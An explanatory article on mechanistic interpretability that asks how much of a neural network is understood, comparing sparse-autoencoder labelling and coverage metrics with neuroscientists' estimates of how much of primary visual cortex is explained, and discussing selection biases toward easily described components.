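# How much of a neural network is understood, when the parts that are easy to describe get most of the attention

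## What it means to understand part of a network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the steps the trained network follows to reach an answer, and in almost all cases they do not know them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three stages: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

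Researchers now have short descriptions for millions of parts of language models, but it is far less clear how much of a model's computation those parts perform. People tend to study and publish the parts that have neat descriptions, so the published parts may be unrepresentative of the rest.

It is also unclear how much a description of one part contributes to understanding a network. Sharkey and colleagues set a high standard for that understanding. One must be able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. A one-line description of a single part can be accurate and still fall far short of this standard.

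### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how this vector changes across the layers. At the first layer it encodes little more than which token is there. After the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns it into a score for every possible next token. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called an activation.

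Attention heads and neurons do most of the updating. Attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions. Neurons work within one position, and each computes a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs. A component is any part that researchers study as a unit, such as a neuron, a head, or a direction in the space of activations.

We can sometimes understand part of a network by describing its neurons one by one. Some neurons in image networks, for example, respond to curves and little else. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem.

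The leading explanation starts from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, so the network adds some amount of one fixed vector when the property is present. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than $m$ features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but represented more of them, with some interference, when each was rarely active.

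In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature, $f_1$ or $f_2$, is either 0 or 1, and only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$ is stored. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means that the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, the share of a feature's variance that can be read back is $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 95% when $p$ is 5% and 67% when $p$ is 25%. A linear readout recovers at most half the variance, however rare the features are, so a failed linear readout does not show that a feature is absent.

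Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees relative to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features themselves don't overlap. Still, if superposition is common, we can't find out how many features there are to explain by counting neurons, and nobody has that number from another source.

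### How a sparse autoencoder gets its labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train in the hope of pulling overlapping features apart. It takes an activation $h$, computes a much longer list of numbers $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each latent has a fixed direction, one column of $D$. The rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is therefore a weighted sum of a few of the many directions, plus a constant. The difference $h - \hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error. Training keeps both this error and the number of active latents low. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examines one SAE with about 131,000 latents,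 of which some 50 are active on an average token.

Researchers deliberately use the word "latent" for something that is only a candidate feature. It takes tests to find out whether a latent matches anything the network itself uses. The number of latents doesn't show how many features there are, because the person training the SAE picks that number in advance. Shi and colleagues note that Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs, came with a caution that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

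A latent has no label until a person or a language model looks at passages on which it is active, often the ones where it is most active, and describes what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues automated this procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded when each latent was active. For each latent, they took 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it was active, and asked a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for a concise description of the pattern. One latent was active on "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They put the cost at $200 per million latents. Labels in this style are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

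### Four meanings of "understood"

Having a label is a weak sense of understanding, because a language model given 40 snippets and asked for a pattern will usually offer one, whether or not a good one exists. Paulo and colleagues print labels for latents that they did not hand-pick for quality. One label reads "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". Another begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". Both latents count equally in a tally of labelled latents.

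A prediction test separates them. The tester gives a language model the label and some new passages, and asks which passages will activate the latent. The label about feminine pronouns scored 0.95 on this test and the label about nouns scored 0.68, where guessing on an even mix of active and inactive passages would score about 0.5. Scores depend on which passages are chosen. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, uses 14 per latent: ten at random, two on which the latent is most active, and two drawn with a preference for strong activity. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that choices made while writing the labels can also change the scores, but a label can still fail the test.

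Someone can predict when a feature is active and still have little idea what it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it moved the model's output towards war. The two topics are related (trade war, bidding war), but nobody would predict this effect from a label based on when the feature is active.

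Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured this. They amplified a feature while the model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in the main activation vector of Google's Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time with labels written from the most activating passages, and 56.5% of the time with labels written from the words that the feature's direction most promotes. The labels written from passages did better on the test of predicting activity.

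Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its score for predicting activity was only 0.6. Across the latents they tested, those whose activity was easier to predict were, if anything, slightly harder to explain by their effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly reports that latents that line up well with their inputs are relatively ineffective for steering the model's output, even when they look relevant to the concept.

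The last and most demanding of the four is to explain how the network computes the component: which earlier components feed it, through which parameters, and why they combine to make it active on only these inputs. SAEs do not directly provide this explanation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an SAE finds directions in the activations, while the mechanisms are in the parameters that act on them. They also describe a good test of such an explanation, in which researchers used their account of the curve-detecting neurons in an image network to build simple replacements by hand, then substituted them for the originals.

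Having one of these four abilities does not imply having the others. The reputation latent has a clear effect but no simple trigger, and many other latents have a simple trigger but no clear effect. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale, with six levels of claim about a feature, and they also warn against assuming that each level implies the others.

### One network, three correct percentages

Now suppose someone announces that they understand 60% of a network. The sentence needs three things before it means anything. It needs a numerator, which is whatever counts as understood, in one of the four senses above. It needs a denominator, the whole that the share is a share of. And it needs a weighting, a rule for how much each item counts. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$, then

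$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{understood}} w_i}{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{whole}} w_i}.$$

The table describes an invented network with ten components, six of which have labels. The third column gives each component's share of the variance in activations across inputs. The fourth gives its share of the effect on the output, measured by how far removing it moves the output. For simplicity, we assume that the shares add up.

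| Component | Label? | Share of variance | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | yes | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | yes | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | yes | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | yes | 3% | 3% |
| 6 | yes | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | no | 40% | 2% |
| 8 | no | 15% | 18% |
| 9 | no | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | no | 5% | 10% |

Coverage is 60% if every component counts equally, 30% if components are weighted by variance, and 50% if they are weighted by effect. All three figures are correct, so any of them could be reported as the coverage.

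The weighting also changes what looks like progress. Labelling component 7 next would raise coverage of variance from 30% to 70%, but coverage of effect only from 50% to 52%. Labelling component 9 instead would raise these figures to 40% and 70%. The standard for counting a component as understood matters just as much. If a label must help predict activity on new inputs, and the labels on components 3 and 6 don't, the three figures fall to 40%, 23% and 40%.

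Real networks can show the same gap between variance and effect. The Anthropic paper selects directions by their average effect on what the model is disposed to say. In one of its experiments, which Shi and colleagues recount, the researchers swapped the part of one concept's vector that lay along such directions for the matching part of another's. That part held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, yet the swap put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for swapping everything else. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved that no general rule connects variance and effect for directions chosen this way, since such a direction may account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

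The invented network is simpler than a real one in two ways. First, the effects of its components add up, whereas in a real network two components may compensate for each other, so that removing either does nothing but removing both has a large effect. It is then unclear how much of that effect to attribute to each. Second, the invented network has a fixed list of components, whereas using a larger SAE on the same real model gives a longer list and a different count.

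A deeper objection to any single figure is that someone can explain every part of a model and still not understand the whole. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) imagine a model that predicts an outcome by adding up 10,000 weighted inputs. Each weight can be explained as the amount its input contributes per unit, so coverage of the parts is 100%. But unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups, nobody gains a usable understanding of why the model predicts what it does. Merry and colleagues therefore score an explanation with two numbers, one for the parts and one for how the parts combine. They caution against claims to have explained some percentage of a model, because it is hard to know beforehand which percentage is the important one to explain. That warning seems right for bare percentages, but a figure reported with its numerator, denominator and weighting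 is still useful because other people can check it and dispute the choices behind it.

Four denominators are in common use:

- Components: the share of all the neurons, heads or latents in a stated list that have an explanation.
- Variance: the share of the variation in activations that the explained parts reproduce.
- Behaviour: the share of the model's performance that survives when the explained parts stand in for the original.
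- Prompts: the share of inputs for which a method gives a satisfying explanation at all. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it at about a quarter for attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another on a single prompt.

Whichever denominator is used, the explained parts are not a random sample of it, because researchers chose them, often for being easy to explain. This leaves open how much of a network's computation is easy to describe, and how to estimate that share without being misled by that selection.

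## How neuroscientists estimated what share of the visual cortex they understood

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with the brain. In 2004, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that about 85% of what the primary visual cortex (V1) does was still unexplained. V1 is the first part of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The estimate was striking because researchers had studied V1's neurons for more than forty years and largely agreed on a standard model of how they respond.

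In that model, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the brightness at each point in a small patch of the image, over the recent past. The weights make up the neuron's receptive field. If $K$ holds the weights and $I$ is the image, the predicted firing rate is

$$r(t) = f\Big(\sum_{x,y,\tau} K(x,y,\tau)\, I(x,y,t-\tau)\Big),$$

where $f$ turns negative sums into zero, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Fuller versions also divide the result by the activity of neighbouring neurons. If the weights are positive on one side of a slanted line and negative on the other, the neuron responds to edges with that slant, which is why people often describe V1 neurons as edge detectors.

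### The arithmetic behind the 85%

In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (2004), Olshausen estimated how much of the primary visual cortex (V1) was understood by multiplying two shares. He estimated that experiments had adequately sampled about 40% of V1 neurons, and that models could predict 30 to 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses under natural viewing. The product is between $0.4 \times 0.3 = 12\%$ and $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$, which leaves roughly 85% unaccounted for.

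The 40% estimate accounts for three reasons experimenters missed neurons. At the time, they mostly lowered a single electrode into the cortex and listened for spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Olshausen estimated that they missed 5 to 10% of neurons because the spikes were too small to detect, another 5 to 10% because the neurons did not respond to the stimuli, and 50 to 60% because the neurons fired too rarely to be noticed. If these groups don't overlap, 20 to 40% of neurons remain. If the three causes are independent, 32 to 45% remain. Olshausen called 40% a generous estimate, and it is reasonable given his inputs.

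The 50 to 60% is the weakest input because it rests on an indirect argument. Spikes use energy, and studies of the brain's energy use imply that the average cortical neuron fires only about once a second. Many published recordings show much higher rates, even without a stimulus, so the experimenters probably recorded from the more active neurons. Olshausen illustrated the effect with an exponential distribution of firing rates. If the true mean is $\mu$ and experimenters notice only neurons that fire faster than $\theta$, they find a share $e^{-\theta/\mu}$ of the population and measure a mean rate of $\mu + \theta$. With a true mean of 1 spike per second and a threshold of 0.9, they miss 59% of the neurons and measure a mean of 1.9 spikes per second.

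Later recordings cast some doubt on this picture. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (2019) cites several studies in which V1 responses in mice and monkeys were not sparse, meaning that activity was not confined to a few neurons at a time. These studies don't settle how many neurons the older experiments missed, but the estimate depends on that number. If low firing rates hid only 20% of neurons, the same arithmetic would give 60 to 70% sampled and 18 to 28% accounted for.

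### Stimuli and theories chosen for convenience

After biased sampling, the second of the five problems on Olshausen's list was biased stimuli. Experimenters mostly used spots, bars and gratings (regular stripes), which are enough to characterise a linear system. But V1 neurons are nonlinear, so their responses to simple patterns may not predict their responses to combinations of those patterns. Experimenters also cannot test every combination. Olshausen calculated that a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey allows $2^{384}$ images, more than $10^{100}$.

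The third problem was biased theories, which Olshausen discussed more fully in a joint review, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005). He wrote that neuroscience rewards "telling a story", so investigators show where a theory explains the data and seldom where it fails. Editors add to the pressure, he wrote, by encouraging them to present "a tidy picture" even when the data are messy.

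The review contains a good example of how a definition can hide failures. Neuroscientists divide V1 neurons into simple cells, which respond to a light or dark bar in a particular place, and complex cells, which respond to either kind of bar and are less sensitive to its position. Under the original definition, a cell is simple only if a map of its receptive field predicts its responses to other stimuli. David Tolhurst, who wrote the section on simple cells, pointed out that anyone who applies this definition literally is bound to understand simple cells, because any cell whose responses the map fails to predict is classed as complex. He illustrated the section with a simple cell whose responses to 500 photographs correlated at 0.73 with a linear prediction. Readers could easily have taken this cell for a typical one if he had not told them that it was the best-predicted cell in the study.

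Olshausen's fourth problem was that the models left out context. Signals from the eyes reach V1 through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), but they make up less than 5% of the excitatory input to the layer that receives them. Most of the rest comes from other cortical neurons, which a model of one neuron's response to one image does not include. The fifth problem was that the models did badly on natural scenes. They often underestimated responses, missed some bursts of firing entirely, and predicted others that never came. Olshausen took this as a sign that the standard model needed more than small repairs.

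### What the product takes for granted

Multiplying the two shares gives the right total only if the unsampled neurons contribute nothing. Let $s$ be the share of neurons sampled, $e_s$ the average share of variance explained in those neurons, and $e_u$ the average share that the same models would explain in the others. Then

$$\text{coverage} = s\,e_s + (1-s)\,e_u.$$

Olshausen and Field in effect set $e_u$ to zero. This fairly reflects what experiments had demonstrated, but it is a pessimistic guess about how far the standard model would extend. If the missed neurons behave like the sampled ones, coverage is 30 to 40% despite the sampling problem. Nobody could say in 2004 which assumption was closer to the truth, because nobody had characterised the missed neurons.

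The product also counts every neuron equally. Under the exponential distribution above, the 41% of neurons that fire faster than 0.9 spikes per second produce 77% of all spikes. If neurons were weighted by how many spikes they produce, and low firing were the only reason for missing them, coverage would roughly double to between 23 and 31%. But it isn't clear that this weighting is better, because a neuron that rarely fires may matter a great deal when it does. Olshausen's slides include results from William Vinje and Jack Gallant, who tested V1 neurons with natural scenes that extended well beyond their receptive fields. Each spike carried on average 1.85 times as much information as when the scene covered only the receptive field.

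A third assumption is that variance measures function. The invented network in the previous section had a component with 40% of the variance and 2% of the effect, and nothing rules out similar cases in the brain. Olshausen also thought that V1 probably helps to infer three-dimensional surfaces from flat images, and he worried that a model could predict every spike without showing how V1 does this.

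Finally, the 30 to 40% figure describes particular models, which left out some of what neuroscientists already knew, such as how neurons adapt to contrast and how a stimulus's surroundings suppress their response. Carandini and colleagues noted that apparently nobody had yet put most of these mechanisms into one model of V1 and tested it on natural movies. The figure was therefore closer to a lower limit on what the field could have predicted.

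### Noise and the ceiling on prediction

A neuron shown the same image twice does not respond in exactly the same way. No model that sees only the image can predict this variation, so researchers usually subtract it before they score the model. They show each test image several times, take the variance across repeats as noise, and call the rest explainable variance. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, give the usual formula for the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE):

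$$\text{FEVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error} - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\text{total variance} - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Suppose a neuron's responses have a total variance of 10, of which 5 is noise, and a model's mean squared error is 8. The model explains $1 - 8/10 = 20\%$ of the total variance. Noise accounts for 5 of the 8 units of error, leaving 3, so the model explains $1 - 3/5 = 40\%$ of the explainable variance.

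The real figures for V1 differed by about as much. In his part of the 2005 review, Gallant reported that one model predicted about 20% of the total variance under simulated natural vision, and that a related model in a later study predicted about 40% of the explainable variance. Olshausen gave a figure of 30 to 40% of "response variance" and didn't mention noise. Putting Gallant's two figures into the product gives a coverage of 8% or 16%, so the treatment of noise alone can change the answer by a factor of two.

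Subtracting noise is a fair way to score a model, but it narrows what the score measures. "Noise" here means any difference between a neuron's responses to repeated showings of the same image, and some of that difference comes from other activity in the brain. Olshausen cited a 1996 experiment in which ongoing activity in the surrounding population accounted for 80% of the variance in a single V1 neuron's responses. A model could account for 100% of the explainable variance and still leave out everything V1 does with signals from the rest of the brain.

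### How the 2005 review disagreed with itself

Carandini and colleagues agreed on a test of understanding, which is whether researchers can predict how the visual system will respond to any image or film, including natural scenes. They disagreed about how far researchers were from doing this for V1. Tolhurst argued that the failure of a simple linear model is a nuisance for people who want a few lines of elegant code, but no reason to think that the visual cortex as a whole is a mystery. Gallant expected a model that handled time better to do substantially better, while Olshausen expected surprises.

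Their figures for different parts of the visual system seem to show understanding draining away as signals move inward from the eye.

| Where | Stimulus | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, one ganglion cell | Flickering spot (white noise) | 81% of variance |
| V1, best-predicted simple cell | Flashed photographs | Correlation of 0.73 |
| V1 neurons | Simulated natural vision | About 40% of explainable variance |
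| V4, a later visual area | Rapid sequence of natural images | About 10% of explainable variance |

Some of that decline is probably real, but the rows are not comparable. The retina score comes from flicker at one fixed contrast, and Jonathan Demb, who wrote that section, warned that performance would drop quickly if almost anything about the stimulus changed. Models of the retina had also concentrated on four of its 15 to 20 types of output cell. The scores also use different units. A correlation has to be squared to give the share of variance explained, so 0.73 corresponds to about 53%.

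### Twenty years of better prediction

Predictions have since become much better, mostly because researchers replaced the standard model with artificial neural networks and trained them on far more data. Du and colleagues recorded 29,608 neurons in V1 of six mice and showed each mouse tens of thousands of natural images. A four-layer network explained 73% of the explainable variance on new images, compared with 31% for a 2005-style model with one linear stage and a simple nonlinearity.

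These scores cover only 14,504 of the neurons, or 49%. Following common practice, Du and colleagues left out every neuron whose explainable variance was less than 15% of the total. If we apply the 2004 rule and count those neurons as unexplained, coverage is $0.49 \times 0.73 = 36\%$ for the network and $0.49 \times 0.31 = 15\%$ for the older kind of model. The 15% matches Olshausen and Field's figure by coincidence, since the species, the stimuli and the reasons for leaving neurons out all differ. Selection still occurs when thousands of neurons are recorded at once, but it now happens through a threshold in the analysis instead of the experimenter's electrode, so everyone can see how many neurons are excluded.

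The largest recent models are called digital twins because each imitates the responses of particular recorded neurons. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons from the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained the shared core of their model on eight of the mice, then fitted the remaining parts to new animals using less than an hour of recording from each. In one mouse with 14 recording sessions, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for noise, ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. Squaring these correlations gives roughly 34 to 58% of explainable variance. This is lower than Du's score, but the stimuli were videos, and responses to videos are harder to predict than responses to still images.

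Wang and colleagues trained the model only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and drifting stripes. That is real progress on the 2005 test, which required predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli. But the model covers only excitatory neurons in mice that passively watch a screen, and making models larger may not keep improving the predictions. *OmniMouse* (2026), a study of still larger models of the mouse brain, cites a 2024 finding by Gokce and Schrimpf that as vision models grow, their behaviour keeps getting closer to that of animals while their match to neural activity levels off.

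### Prediction without a description

The two goals in the 2005 review were a model that predicts well and "a compact description" of what each stage of vision computes. A receptive field provided both a prediction and a description, because the weights used to make the prediction could also be viewed as a picture. A digital twin predicts much better, but it is itself a large neural network that nobody knows how to summarise. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) write in *Letting the neural code speak* that "prediction does not yield interpretation".

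Models that predict neural responses about equally well can still represent the same stimulus differently. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of digital twin on the same recordings from mouse V1. Two of them predicted responses almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers then used a simple linear readout of each twin's internal activations to identify which of eight orientations a pattern of stripes had. It was right 78% of the time for one twin and 61% for the other. At most one of the two can accurately reflect how V1 represents orientation, and their prediction scores don't show which is better. Across all eight kinds, the twins that predicted better tended to have orientation information that was easier to read out, so prediction accuracy is some evidence of how a twin represents stimuli,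 but not enough to determine it.

A digital twin is still useful for finding descriptions, because researchers can run experiments on it that would be too long for an animal. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes neurons whose receptive fields have one part that needs a fixed pattern and another that tolerates variation. For one analysis, the team ran 10,000 image fragments per neuron through the twin.

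Du and colleagues tried to shrink the predictor. They found that two layers did nearly as well as four, and then fitted a separate "minimodel" to each neuron. All the minimodels share a first layer of 16 image filters, most of which look like edges or spots. The second layer combines these using further filters, an average of 32 for a mouse neuron and 7 for a monkey neuron. The minimodels explained 71% of explainable variance in mice and 56% in monkeys, the same as a much wider network fitted to all the neurons together. One can learn something by inspecting a minimodel, but the second-layer filters did not fall into a few types that recur across neurons. Even with a modest description of each neuron, the full description of V1 would therefore be very long.

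Lad and colleagues used the shortest descriptions, written in ordinary language. For each of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 of macaque monkeys, they used a digital twin to search 1.2 million images for the 15 that should excite the neuron most and the 15 that should excite it least. A language model read captions of these images and wrote a hypothesis about what the neuron prefers and what suppresses it. An image generator drew new pictures from the hypothesis, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. For 96% of V4 neurons, pictures of what the neuron should prefer raised the predicted response above the 95th percentile of its responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 98% of neurons in V4 but only 56% in V1, perhaps because the relevant patterns in V1 are too fine-grained to describe in words.

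This is far better than anyone managed for V4 in 2005, when Gallant wrote of that area that "most of the knowable is still unknown". But Lad and colleagues got these percentages by testing the descriptions on the twin, not on the monkeys, and their test covers the extremes of a neuron's range. A description can identify the images that excite a neuron most and still poorly predict its response to an ordinary scene.

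An accurate short description of what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how the surrounding circuit produces the response. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* (2024) describes a model that reproduces many known properties of V1, including simple and complex cells, from a few rules about how neurons connect. But its authors write that the field still lacks a coherent explanation of how V1's many computations coexist in the same tissue.

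### The same estimate for an artificial network

Researchers repeating Olshausen and Field's estimate for a language model would have two large advantages. They could record every unit on any input they liked. They would also have almost no noise to subtract, because running the same network twice on the same input gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Any larger error in an explanation's predictions would therefore come from the explanation itself.

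The coverage formula from the previous section still works, with a graded score in place of a yes or no. If $e_i$ is the share of component $i$'s variance that an explanation predicts on new inputs, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the component's weight, as before. Someone has to fix the list of components in advance, but nobody has to explain all of them. If each component simply passes or fails a test and all count equally, a random sample of 400 gives the overall share to within about five percentage points, however large the network is. The sample has to be truly random, and a component that nobody manages to explain must stay in it with a score of zero.

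The inputs matter as much as the components. They should come from the network's ordinary use, in their usual proportions, just as Olshausen wanted natural scenes instead of gratings. Rare activity is hard to study even with perfect recording. A latent active on one token in a million would be active about ten times in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, too few to provide the 40 snippets used for each label. Dropping such latents for lack of data repeats neuroscientists' old bias towards neurons that fire often.

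Predicting activity without understanding it is a bigger problem for artificial networks than for brains, because a copy of the network would score 100% without anyone understanding anything. The share of variance explained therefore means little unless one also knows how long or complicated the explanation is. Du and colleagues show how to report both. In mouse V1, their score rises from 31% for a linear model with a simple nonlinearity to 61% for a network with one layer, 71% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth layer adds nothing. For a language model, the equivalent curve of score against complexity would start with one-line labels and end at 100% with the full set of parameters. The useful figure would be the highest score reached by an explanation that a person can still read.

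## How clean components come to be over-represented

Researchers usually pick which parts of a network they describe. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) is a rare exception. It describes all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, whether or not they looked promising. A newer model, GPT-4, wrote a short label for each neuron and then used only the label to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. Each label's score reflects the correlation between these guesses and the neuron's real activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the label is useless.

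Most of the labels were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports a mean score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. OpenAI found a little over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total. Someone who drew 20 neurons at random would have had only a 6% chance of getting one of these. But 1,000 neurons provide plenty of examples to publish, and a reader who saw only those would think GPT-2 XL was easy to understand.

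The 0.3% figure probably underestimates the share of neurons that have a good short description. A neuron can score low because it has no such description, or because GPT-4 failed to find or use one. Larger explainer models got higher scores, and so did labels that GPT-4 revised after thinking of counterexamples. People wrote better labels than GPT-4, but theirs also scored poorly. OpenAI described most of the high-scoring neurons as "not very interesting" and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand.

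### Five places where selection enters

An explanation passes through several choices before anyone reads it. Someone chooses a task, a component, the inputs to inspect, the label to keep, and the results to publish. Each choice can favour clean cases a little, and these preferences multiply. If a clean case is $r_i$ times as likely as a messy one to get through stage $i$, then

$$\text{odds of clean among published} = \text{odds of clean at the start} \times r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4 r_5.$$

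Suppose that 10% of cases are clean and that a clean case is twice as likely as any other to pass each of the five stages. The odds that a case is clean then rise from 1:9 to 32:9, so 78% of the published cases are clean. The factor of two is invented, but the example shows that the published record can become very unlike the network without anyone behaving badly.

Task choice matters because some tasks have a neat solution that a researcher can recognise. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published an account of how a small version of GPT-2 finishes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary". In their account, it roughly finds the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. This rule works on sentences with that pattern, but it fails on "Ann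 told Tom that Sue was ill and that Sue liked soup, so Tom took some soup to", where it gives "Ann" instead of "Sue". A model that gets the second kind of sentence right must be using another method, which the original task could not reveal. People choose prompts for attribution graphs in a similar way, picking ones with a solution they can recognise.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) provides some direct evidence that the components chosen for study are modestly easier to explain than random ones. It examines neurons in GPT-2 Large that promote one particular next word, and uses a language model to explain the attention heads that work with them. As a check, it repeats the procedure on 20 randomly chosen neurons in each of the last five layers. The scores leaned slightly towards the high end for the original neurons (a skewness of −0.13) and towards the low end for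 the random ones (+0.23), where the explanations were also less useful for predicting what the neurons did.

SAEs also filter out some features before anyone looks at the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was the sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200, in a 100-dimensional space. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

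Those SAEs still reproduced about 71% of the variance, because the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature activity here. An SAE can therefore do well on its training objective while missing nearly all the rare features. Unlike real features, the features in this setup were independent of each other, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models. But the bias towards common features probably will, and it resembles the bias towards frequently firing neurons in the early recordings from V1.

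### The same neuron on different text

After choosing a component, a researcher chooses which inputs to look at, and this can change what the component seems to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found an example in BERT, a language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences through it and recorded the 768 numbers its last layer produces to represent each sentence. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

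The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters were taking something out, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone using only one of these sources would have had good reason to write a confident label, and the other two would have shown it was wrong.

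Neuron 221 was not an isolated case. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. The table gives the share of sets in which both saw a pattern.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a randomly chosen neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
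| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four text sources that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. The most worrying result is that random directions also showed patterns, since nobody would claim that the network uses a random direction as a component. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. Each source also occupies its own region, so a direction that picks out one cluster in the novels picks out an unrelated cluster in Wikipedia.

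Some meanings did hold across sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity increased. This was true of 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia sources. For 5.9% of pairs, both sources showed a steady change in the same direction. That is about twice the 3.1% expected if the two sources were unrelated, but much less than either source alone would have suggested.

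One simple remedy is to use several sources. Another is to look beyond the strongest activations, but people have little incentive to do this under the usual scoring. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that in the GPT-2 XL census, labels written from a neuron's top five activations scored best, and including weaker activations lowered the scores.

### Keeping the best label and showing the best example

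Labelling methods often generate several labels and keep the one with the highest score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, by Choi and colleagues, which generates labels from different subsets of a neuron's strongest activations and then trains a cheaper labelling model on the highest-scoring ones. This is a sensible way to get better labels, but the highest score is partly due to luck.

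Luck can raise the winning label's score considerably when the test is short. Suppose a test uses 14 passages, as *SAEBench* does, and five candidate labels are each right about 70% of passages in the long run, with independent errors. Each label has a 16% chance of getting at least 12 of the 14 right, but the best of the five has a 58% chance. Testing the winner again on new passages removes this advantage.

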